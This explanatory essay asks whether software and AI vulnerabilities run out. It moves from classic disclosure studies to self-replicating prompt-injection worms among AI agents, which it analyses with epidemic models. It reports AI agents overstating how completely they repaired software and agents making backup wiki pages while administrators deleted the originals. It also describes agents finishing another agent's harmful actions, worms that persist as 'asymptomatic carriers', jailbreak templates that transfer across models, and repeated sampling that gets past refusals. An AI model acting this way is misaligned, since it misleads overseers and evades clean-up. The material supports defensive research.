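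The result about prompts also doesn't apply directly to a filter that sees the answer. If the model replies in plain language, an exchange classifier can detect the harmful content even if it couldn't read the request. An attacker would also have to get the model to disguise its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues found that filtering answers can be impossible too, but in a more specific setting.

The probe in Anthropic's final system reads the activity of the protected model, which must work out what a request means before it can answer, so the probe does not have to solve the puzzle itself. The theorem is about filters that are separate from the model, so it does not rule out a probe that catches these requests, or show that one would work. The testers found one high-risk weakness in the system that uses the probe.

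## Does ordinary software run out of flaws?

A flaw in ordinary software is usually a specific mistake in the code, whereas the weaknesses of an AI model are hard to count. Once programmers fix the mistake properly, attackers can never use it again in an updated copy. A program that nobody adds to therefore has a limited number of flaws, and repairs could use them up much as an epidemic runs out of hosts to infect. Whether they do in practice depends on how many flaws there are. Finding 25 makes a big difference if the program has 50, but almost none if it has 5,000.

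### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that the search for flaws might do more harm than good. When a researcher reports a flaw and the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw too, and use it against everyone who is slow to install the patch. Call the cost of these public attacks P. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is some probability, r, that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. The attacker then uses it in secret, at a cost Q, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

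r(P + Q) > P.

If the secret attacks would cost half as much as the public ones, r has to be more than two thirds.

The value of r depends on the stock of flaws. If people eventually find most of a program's flaws, somebody will probably rediscover any given one. If they find only a small fraction, reporting a flaw mostly tells attackers about something they would never have found.

To estimate the stock, Rescorla used a standard model from software engineering in which every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. If a program starts with N flaws and people find each at a rate b, the expected number of discoveries per unit of time is

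Nbe^(−bt).

Discoveries therefore become rarer as the stock runs down. If they do not, the stock may be so large that repairs hardly affect it.

The data came from ICAT, a public database of flaws run by NIST. Rescorla counted the flaws reported in each quarter after release for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Each system had between 39 and 111 flaws, and none showed a significant decline in reports. Rescorla then grouped flaws from a wider range of programs by the year they entered the software. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

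Pooling all 1,391 usable flaws did produce a downward curve, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. Rescorla thought this exaggerated the depletion, because programs released near the end of the period could not yet have any old flaws. Even at that rate of depletion, reporting flaws was of doubtful benefit, because it makes the public attacks happen sooner. With future costs discounted at 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher.

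But Rescorla's failure to find a decline does not show that there was none. For FreeBSD 4.0, the best-fitting curve had a half-life of about two years, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with both fairly rapid depletion and none at all. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching, and a growing number of searchers could keep reports steady while the number of remaining flaws fell. He concluded only that the evidence could not confirm that finding flaws was worth the effort.

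### Old code in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with better data on a single system, OpenBSD. The developers of this free operating system have long made security a priority, and they keep a public record of every change to its code. Ozment and Schechter collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one back to the version that introduced it. This gave much more reliable ages than ICAT, which often listed only recent versions as affected.

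Of the 140 flaws, 62% were already present in version 2.3, where the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. The researchers tried seven models of how discoveries slow down, and one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws.

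The number of old flaws remaining fell slowly. Half of the old flaws that were found had gone undetected for at least 2.6 years. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used less data and made the decline look earlier and steeper than it was.

Meanwhile, programmers kept adding flaws. Ozment and Schechter list the version that introduced each flaw and the version that was current when somebody found it, so we can separate the old code from the new.

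| Location of the flaw | Found in the first four years | Found in the last three and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| Code present at the start | 58 (14.5 a year) | 29 (8.3 a year) |
| Code added or changed later | 22 (5.5 a year) | 31 (8.9 a year) |
| Total | 80 (20 a year) | 60 (17.1 a year) |

From the first period to the second, the number of flaws found per year fell by 43% in the old code but by only 14% overall. In the second period, more than half of the flaws found were in newer code, although at least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the start.

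The amount of new code was a poor guide to how many flaws it contained. The code added in version 2.8 had no reported flaws, while the code added in version 2.4 had 33 per million lines. Version 2.4 introduced security programs such as OpenSSL, which probably attracted more people looking for flaws.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. In both programs the number of known flaws per line fell over time. In newly written code it rose and fell without a clear trend, so Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Part of the overall fall arises because the study could include only flaws found by 2020. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days and a tenth more than seven years, so a version released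 in 2019 would look safer than it was. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the most recent releases.

None of these studies measured how much effort went into finding flaws. If people lost interest in OpenBSD's old code, reports would fall even though the flaws were still there. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people repairing flaws in Mozilla's software and in the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. The number of repairs may therefore change because more or fewer people are working on them, rather than because the number of remaining flaws has changed.

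### When two people find the same flaw

The overlap between searches gives another way to estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose two teams search it independently and each finds 50 flaws. If 25 of these are the same, the second team found half of the flaws the first team found, and so presumably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 100. If only two are the same, the estimate rises to about 1,250.

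Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws, which have no public patch. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, their report for the research organisation RAND, covers exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public at the end of that period. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

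On these figures, when researchers repair a flaw, it is seldom one that a particular attacker has. This doesn't prove that software has a huge number of flaws. Ablon and Bogart point out that flaws may be few but very hard to find. People who hunt for secret exploits may also look in different places from people who publish their discoveries, in which case their discoveries would overlap little even in a program with few flaws. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than reading code does.

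Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports signs that attackers and researchers were later finding the same flaws more often, though nobody could measure the exact rate. One explanation is that vendors had left fewer kinds of flaw exploitable, as we would expect if the stock of useful flaws were shrinking. Another is that both groups read the same published research and get the same ideas.

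The number of zero-days detected in attacks fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, but Google warns against treating this as proof of progress. Attackers may need fewer zero-days if older flaws still work on unpatched phones. They may also have switched to other targets. Zero-days in browsers fell from 26 to 15 as browsers became harder to attack and more attackers turned to exploits that need no click from the victim, which usually target other parts of a device.

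### Patches that leave a way round

Repairing one flaw may also leave a closely related one in place. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone worked for Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the whole year, Google counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, including eight variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in the previous two years.

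The patches had failed in several ways. For one flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, programmers had blocked the known exploit's route without correcting the underlying mistake, so attackers reached it by another route. An iPhone patch rejected a number if it was too large but not if it was too small. Programmers had fixed a flaw in WebKit, Safari's engine, in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were using the flaw by 2022.

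A patch like this removes one attack from the residual attack set but leaves similar ones, and it also shows attackers where to look. Stone therefore recommends that vendors find the root cause of each exploited flaw, search for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and check whether the patch can be bypassed. An attacker who loses an exploit would then have to find an entirely new flaw.

These percentages measure the share of exploited flaws that were variants, not how often patches fail. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of patches that left no exploitable variant. Some of the rise since 2020 may come from analysts getting better at recognising variants.

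### AI attackers that read the patch

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, studied what happens after a repair. They had AI agents attack and defend software in five test environments whose flaws had no published fixes. One analysis covered 524 testing periods in which the original exploit had stopped working and nobody changed the software. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit worked.

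In another analysis, the defending agent changed the code first, and the attacking agent then responded. The attacker won 115 of these 117 rounds, but this does not mean that 98% of patches fail.

The rounds were not independent trials, because the agents continued the same sessions from one round to the next, with the software as the previous round had left it. A single hole that the defender never closed could therefore produce a long run of defeats. The same hole could likewise be counted in several successive test periods. Some of those periods came while the defender was still working, so the 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. The software was not necessarily secure in the other 432 periods, because it had withstood only the exploits that the researchers tested.

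The attacker could read the defender's patch and, when available, the original exploit. This is realistic for open-source software, where anyone can inspect a patch, but it makes the defender's task harder than against an attacker who had seen neither.

An attacker could also win without breaking in, because the defender lost if its patch stopped the program from building or working properly. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so we can't tell how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a patch that had worked at first. In at least one, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and a later attack succeeded. Another 25 wins came from two environments where none of seven AI systems earned any credit for repairs in separate tests, so the defenders there may never have fixed the original flaw.

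The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In 12 cases with a known score, an agent reported that it had completely repaired software in one of these environments, but nine of those repairs received less than full marks. Someone who relied on such reports would overestimate how fast the number of flaws was falling.

### How to recognise depletion

A falling number of reports does not prove that flaws are running out, and a steady number does not prove that they aren't. Suppose programmers add a flaws a year, and people find and fix each remaining flaw at a rate b. The stock, N, then changes at the rate

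dN/dt = a − bN,

and people find bN flaws a year. The stock eventually settles at a/b. At that point they find exactly a flaws a year, as many as programmers add, however good the search is.

The table compares two programs that start with 1,000 flaws and gain 50 a year. The search rate is 0.1 a year for one and 0.5 for the other.

| Years | Slow search: flaws left | Slow search: found per year | Fast search: flaws left | Fast search: found per year |
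|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 909 | 91 | 431 | 216 |
| 5 | 803 | 80 | 174 | 87 |
| 10 | 684 | 68 | 106 | 53 |

After five years, people find flaws in the two programs at almost the same rate, but one has nearly five times as many flaws left.

Evidence of depletion therefore has to come from unchanged code, searched with similar methods and effort. If flaws are running out, Neuhaus and Plattner expect repairs to become less frequent. A second search with the same tool should also find much less than the first, separate searches should turn up more of the same flaws, and most of the flaws still being found should be in recent code. OpenBSD showed the first and last of these signs, but there was no measure of search effort.

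### The 2026 searches of Firefox

In 2026 the search rate rose abruptly for some programs. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began working with Anthropic in February. heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Mozilla's security staff then found dozens more, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. VPN Central's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* reports a total of 423 fixes across that month's releases, including flaws found through other AI searches, Mozilla's own research and outside reports.

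How unusual this was depends on the counting method. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* explains that Mozilla's official notice for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries because it groups many flaws together. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 flaws from such notices and public databases, an average of about 23 per major version. By this rough comparison, the official count for Firefox 150 was less than twice the earlier average.

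Mozilla wrote after the search that "the defects are finite," and it expected that defenders would be able to find them all. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

Any one version of a program has a finite number of defects, but we can't tell from the count of 271 how many remain. The search with Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws as the search with Opus 4.6, which gives no sign of depletion but isn't good evidence against it either, because the tool had changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-written security reports as unwanted "slop" that looked plausible but was often wrong.

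The best test would be to run Mythos Preview again on the repaired code, with the same effort. If it found 200 more flaws, the first search had removed only a small share of them. If it found ten, the first search had found nearly all the flaws this model could find, though a better model might find others, as Mythos Preview did after Opus 4.6. It would also help to know how many of the 271 flaws outsiders had found independently, and how many were in recently written code.

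Finding flaws faster does not by itself eliminate them, because people still have to repair them. More than 100 people contributed to Mozilla's effort, according to VPN Central. Firefox's code also keeps changing, so even a perfect search of one version would miss flaws that programmers add to the next. Searching each change before release would let fewer new flaws reach users, which would lower the number that remain in the long run.

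## Can AI agents that infect one another become immune?

An AI agent that someone has cleared of a malicious instruction is just as likely to follow the next copy, unlike a corrected program, which stays corrected. This matters most for attacks that pass from agent to agent, because they spread like a disease and epidemic models apply to them directly.

### From email assistants to working agents

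*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a worm, Morris II, that spreads between AI email assistants. These assistants store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when they write replies. A malicious message can therefore enter one assistant's store, reappear in a reply and reach the next assistant.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that wrote to ten uninfected ones would infect two on average, which is enough for a large outbreak. This was a controlled experiment, so it showed that such a worm was feasible but not that one was spreading through real email.

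*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and shared images. A single doctored image placed in one agent's memory infected almost all the others within 27 to 31 rounds. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated the spread of malicious text in groups of 10 to 50 agents. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest group in about five turns. But when the agents' memory system rated the malicious text as unimportant, they stopped retrieving it and the infection died out within about three turns.

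The 2026 studies attacked software that people actually use, though still on isolated test systems. *AgentWorm* targeted OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the malicious text in its configuration, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Of 2,250 attempts, 63% succeeded, ranging from 40% for agents running the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, passed an infection along a chain of three hand-overs between different agent platforms without adapting it to each one. (The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a different kind of threat, since it uses a language model to work out how to break into ordinary computers.)

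### Recovery without immunity

In the simulations of Gu and colleagues, each agent kept a limited album of recent images. New images pushed out old ones, so an infected agent recovered when the doctored image dropped out of its album. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects the agent it is questioning, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Only half of the agents ask questions in each round, and only they can infect others, so

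dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

This equation has no term for immune agents. An agent that has lost the image can receive it again in the next round. If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at

1 − 2γ/β,

and otherwise it falls to zero.

Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is then 4, and 75% of the agents are infected at any given time. The other 25% are susceptible, but they are not always the same agents. A disease with an R₀ of 4 that left people immune would infect about 98% of a well-mixed population and then die out for lack of hosts. Among these agents, the infection continues even though each may have recovered many times.

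The share of agents that stays infected, 75%, equals the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R₀. Making three quarters of these agents permanently immune would end the spread, but temporary recoveries at the same rate would not, however many there were.

Infections on OpenClaw do not fade with time. *AgentWorm* reports that in each of 90 tests, researchers restarted an infected agent five times, and the malicious text was still in its configuration every time. The agent recovers only if somebody intervenes, for example by resetting the configuration file. A reset does not change the model, which still cannot reliably distinguish other agents' messages from its owner's instructions. The study therefore uses the SIS epidemic model, in which a cleaned agent is immediately vulnerable again, so cleaning up infections does not reduce the number of potential hosts.

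### How much cleaning would end the spread?

*AgentWorm* estimates the lasting infected share from three quantities. Each infected agent contacts k others per cycle of interaction, each contact succeeds with probability a, and operators clean a fraction γ of the infected agents per cycle. The study converts these into continuous rates of infection and recovery,

β_c = ln(1 + ka) and γ_c = −ln(1 − γ),

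and the infected share settles at

1 − γ_c/β_c.

R₀ is β_c/γ_c. With five contacts per cycle and 5% of infections cleaned, R₀ ranges from 21 for Kimi-K2.5 to 32 for Minimax-M2.5. Both figures are above the range for measles, largely because an infected agent stays infectious for 20 cycles on average. Between 95% and 97% of agents would be infected at any time. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, R₀ would drop to between 1.6 and 2.4, but 37% to 58% of agents would still be infected.

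The infection dies out when γ_c is greater than β_c, which rearranges to

γ > ka/(1 + ka).

Early in an outbreak, one infected agent becomes 1 + ka infected agents in a cycle, so operators have to remove more than the increase to shrink the outbreak. With five contacts (k = 5) and a 60% success rate (a = 0.6), one infected agent becomes four, so operators must clean more than 75% of infected agents each cycle.

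A patch could instead lower the chance that an infection spreads on each contact. If operators clean 5% of infections per cycle, the infection dies out only when that chance is below about 1%. A patch that cut it from 60% to 6% would reduce the long-run share of infected agents only from 96% to 80%.

| Success per contact | Lasting infected share if operators clean 5% per cycle | Lasting infected share if they clean 50% | Cleaning per cycle needed to end the spread |
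|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| 60% | 96% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 6% | 80% | None | 23% |
| 1% | None | None | 4.8% |

These projections are for identical agents that each have five contacts, a number the researchers assumed and did not measure. A real network may have hubs, such as agents in many busy group chats, which could keep an infection going even if the average agent had few contacts. Hubs would also be an obvious place for operators to start cleaning.

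The success rates probably exaggerate the danger too. The attacking agent had up to three attempts at each target, with up to eight turns per attempt. On the first attempt alone, success was 62% for Minimax-M2.5 and 22% for Kimi-K2.5. For these rates, the formula gives 51% of Minimax agents and 7% of Kimi agents still infected if half of the infections are cleaned per cycle. Real channels also carry many other messages, and people may notice a suspicious request, so *AgentWorm* predicts slower spread outside the laboratory.

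Some infections also weaken as they spread. When each agent had to write out the malicious text for the next, the wording drifted and the chain lasted three hand-overs on average. Chains that passed on a web link averaged 4.1 hand-overs, and those that passed on an add-on file averaged 4.8, out of a maximum of five in the test. The formula uses a constant success rate, so it fits links and files better than text that agents rewrite.

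### Catching another agent's bad plan

An infection may not need an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, which Tencent's Zhuque Lab published in September 2026, proposes that an agent could occasionally hit on a harmful shortcut by itself and pass it to others. To test how easily an agent would adopt such a shortcut, the researchers built 20 scenarios and ran each in three ways. The agent received an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, or another agent's unfinished work, whose next step was harmful. In the last case, the only new instruction was to continue. They counted harm only if the agent carried out the prohibited action.

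| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts something harmful may still be quite likely to finish it once it is under way. A safety test that used only ordinary tasks would miss this tendency, and one that used direct requests would underestimate it, though only slightly for Qwen3.8-27B.

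The experiment was small, with one run of each scenario in each condition. It found no harm in 20 ordinary tasks, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The unsafe work came from a modified model with weakened safeguards, so work that goes wrong naturally might have a different effect.

When the researchers removed the last part of the unsafe work, deepseek-v4-flash did no harm, but it never completed the task safely either, because it ran out of time or left the task unresolved. In 60 shortened runs, glm-5.3-flash-ioa caused harm six times, always when the remaining work included a complete action ready to execute. The study recommends that an agent taking over a task check whether it has permission for each consequential action, whatever the previous agent planned.

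An unsafe plan also needs a route to other agents. The Tencent researchers examined 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents and found possible routes between runs that were supposed to be separate. By default, the tool mini-SWE-agent let two containers (isolated environments on the same computer) share a network, and a program in one could read fresh data from the other. Switching off the receiving container's network closed the route. Another tool, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of direct connection failed.

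These experiments tested adoption and communication separately. No agent discovered a hidden channel on its own, and no plan travelled along a chain of agents, so the study did not show a self-sustaining outbreak. In its simplest model, R₀ is the number of hand-overs an unsafe session makes before it ends, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. If the measured adoption rates applied, R₀ would exceed 1 with three hand-overs at 40% or two at 95%. But nobody has measured the number of hand-overs, and an agent that carries out a harmful action does not necessarily pass it on.

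Resetting a session gives no lasting immunity in this model either, and a clean-up can miss copies kept elsewhere. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board, they made backup pages while the wiki's administrators were deleting the originals.

### A cure that spreads between agents

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tried to give agents an immunity that spreads the way the infection does. A few defending agents check their own conversations for malicious images. When they find one, they create a harmless image that ranks above it in a memory search, then share this "cure" in ordinary chats. An agent with both images in its album retrieves the cure and stops behaving badly, and an agent that receives the cure first is protected from the malicious image.

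The simulations had 128 agents, four of them defenders. The share of agents misbehaving peaked at 55% to 78%, depending on the attack, and fell to about 3% or less by the 50th round. Without the cure, 94% to 99% of agents were misbehaving in that round. The cure came too late to prevent most infections, since around 90% of agents had been infected at least once by the end.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to the immunity people have after an illness, but it lasts only until the cure drops out of the album. Agents with small albums lost the cure sooner, and more of them became infected in total. A new attack built from the cure itself caused a second wave with a lower peak than the first, so the old cure gave some protection against it.

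Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that this suppresses the infection instead of curing it. Agents that keep retrieving the same image start to have the same conversations, a problem that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Ma and colleagues propose instead that each agent rehearse its coming conversations in several personas. If the answers are suspiciously alike, the agent either undoes its recent additions to memory or runs a binary search of its album to find and delete the malicious image. This reduced the share of agents ever infected from more than 95% to less than 5.5%.

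Deleting the image cleans the agent but leaves it as vulnerable as before. It works so well because it can remove an infection before the agent passes it on. People could hardly inspect and clean three quarters of all infected agents in every cycle, but an automatic check might, as long as it keeps running and attackers don't learn to evade it.

### What would make immunity last?

One option is to change how an agent can use its memory. Zha and Wang point out that a persistent infection requires the agent to store untrusted text, later read it back into the model, and then do something risky. Their defence labels text from untrusted sources, keeps it from re-entering the model as trusted memory, and restricts risky actions after the agent has read outside content. They prove that this prevents any attack from completing all three steps in sequence. The guarantee depends on the labels surviving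 every time an agent copies or summarises the text.

OpenClaw already has a simpler protection, an optional sandbox that confines the agent's file changes to a temporary container and discards them when the session ends. In the *AgentWorm* tests, the sandbox reduced the attack's success rate to zero for every model and every route of infection. The models were no harder to fool, but the sandbox kept the malicious text from persisting. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read enabled the sandbox.

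Other defences were less effective than they looked. Forbidding unapproved commands stopped the harmful actions, but agents still saved the malicious text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. *AgentWorm* calls these agents "asymptomatic carriers". An operator who watched only for harmful commands would think the outbreak was over. Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Even then, operators would still have to clean about 65% of infections per cycle.

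Protecting an agent's memory does not help if the infection can persist somewhere else. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found prompt injections that copy themselves. In the simplest example, described in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an email assistant included the injection in its reply, so the email thread carried it to the next reader. A check on messages might catch this. Cohen and colleagues designed one for the Morris II worm that detected every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

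OpenAI also now trains future models on the self-copying injections, which it found in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI expects those models to be more robust, but this has not yet been shown. There was no sign of such attacks in real incidents, and Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, adds that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tools.

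Such training could make a large difference. In OpenAI's tests of ordinary indirect prompt injections, the failure rate fell from about 3.8% to 0.2% with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a worm succeeded at those rates on each contact, and in each cycle every agent had five contacts and 5% of infected agents were cleaned. About 70% of agents running the earlier model would remain infected, but the worm would die out among Astra agents. Real worms might spread more easily, because they can try repeatedly and attackers can design them for the new model.

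A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o recognised and ignored attacks more often than the older GPT-3.5, but infections spread better among GPT-4o agents, partly because GPT-3.5 often garbled the text it was supposed to copy.

Closing channels, for instance by revoking access, reduces the number of contacts. At the average success rate of 63%, operators would have to clean about 76% of infected agents per cycle if each had five contacts, but only 39% if each had one. This protection lasts as long as the channels stay closed, and the Tencent audit suggests that operators do not always know which ones are open.

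Many agents have to communicate to be useful, so Lee and Tiwari tried to make the remaining channels safer. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. When agents' text was marked with a special symbol, 76% of attacks still succeeded after the researchers adapted them to the marking. Using both defences stopped every attack in the test. But the researchers wrote those attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

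## Where does the comparison with epidemics fail?

In Newman's model, people become immune only by catching the disease, so protection always requires an outbreak. A software company, however, can repair systems that nobody has attacked. But an attack does not by itself protect its victim from the next one, and an AI agent can catch the same infection again right after a reset.

### Fixing every system at once

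A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version without customers having to install anything.

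Patching a hosted model provides wider coverage than immunity from infection, because an epidemic misses many people with few contacts, while an update reaches every deployment, even those with few connections. The protection may still be only partial, and the patch stops a worm only if it brings R₀ below 1.

The advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies the way it recalled the GPT-4o update. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but determined ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't guarantee that anyone will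 adopt it.

Whether people install a patch probably depends on the attack. In a prompt injection, the owner of the copy is the victim and has a reason to install the fix. In a jailbreak, the person running the copy may be the attacker, who has good reason to keep the old version and can also switch off any filters that came with the model or remove its safeguards by training it further. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

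For downloaded copies, patching can be less effective than immunity gained through infection. People who recover from measles become immune automatically, and an epidemic reaches the hubs first without anyone having to find them. A fix for an open-weight model protects only the copies whose owners install it. New downloads of the old version can also replenish the vulnerable population, as new machines did after the computer worms.

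Developers therefore have to do more before they release the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which people first get only partial access, so the developer can watch how they use the model and change its safeguards or release plans. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. This has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

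### When every host is the same

People's immune systems differ, so even a severe epidemic usually spares some of those it reaches, but computers that run the same program share its flaws. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that these shared flaws made the dominance of Microsoft's products a security risk. They called this dominance a "monoculture", the farming term for growing a single crop.

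People disputed from the start whether software monocultures exist. WannaCry later gave some support to both sides, since the worm spread around the world but almost all its victims ran Windows 7. A hosted AI model is closer to a true monoculture, because all customers using the same version share the same weights.

In a monoculture, patching can look better or worse than immunity, depending on whether the fix works. Suppose 1,000 systems run the same model and an update has a 5% chance of creating a serious new weakness. The update exposes 50 systems on average, but the actual result is either all of them or none. If the systems were divided equally among 20 unrelated models, each with its own update and the same 5% risk, the average would still be 50, but there would be almost no chance of exposing all 1,000.

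Diversity among models can also stop a worm without any patching. Suppose a worm has an R₀ of 5 when every agent runs the model it was written for. If ten equally common models are scattered at random through the network and the worm works on only one, nine of every ten contacts are immune. R₀ falls to 0.5, so the worm dies out.

This works only if different models have different weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using attacks from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

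The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, produced successful attacks on nine models and in 21 scenarios with minimal changes.

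Using several suppliers therefore gives much less protection than the simple calculation suggests. If the worm always succeeds against one of the ten models and succeeds on 44% of tries against the rest, its R₀ is about 2.5 instead of 0.5. This is only an illustration, because the competition's attacks did not copy themselves. Transfer may also be less common than it looks, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use against others.

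A mixture of models also includes a weakest one. An attacker who needs only one victim can look for that model, whereas a worm has to work on most of the systems it meets. So adding a less robust model to a network might slow a worm while making the network easier to break into.

### Attackers who keep trying

A virus does not choose its mutations or decide whom to infect. Attackers can do both, and they can try as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

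1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a fix halves an attack's success rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds falls only from about 86% to 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

For 1,000 attempts to carry a 10% risk, the developer would have to cut the success rate to about a nineteenth of its original level. The attempts can come from one person or from 1,000 people who try once each.

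A patch that halves an attack's success rate could stop a worm that is barely able to spread, because it halves R₀, for example from 1.8 to 0.9, and an epidemic dies out when R₀ is below 1. The same patch could only delay a person who keeps trying, so patching looks less effective against such a person than epidemic theory would suggest.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that repeating a request can get a harmful answer even without a clever attack. In their main test, Llama 2, an older open-weight model, gave no harmful answers to 50 plainly worded harmful requests. When they then sent each request 100 times without changing a word, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses once may not refuse every time.

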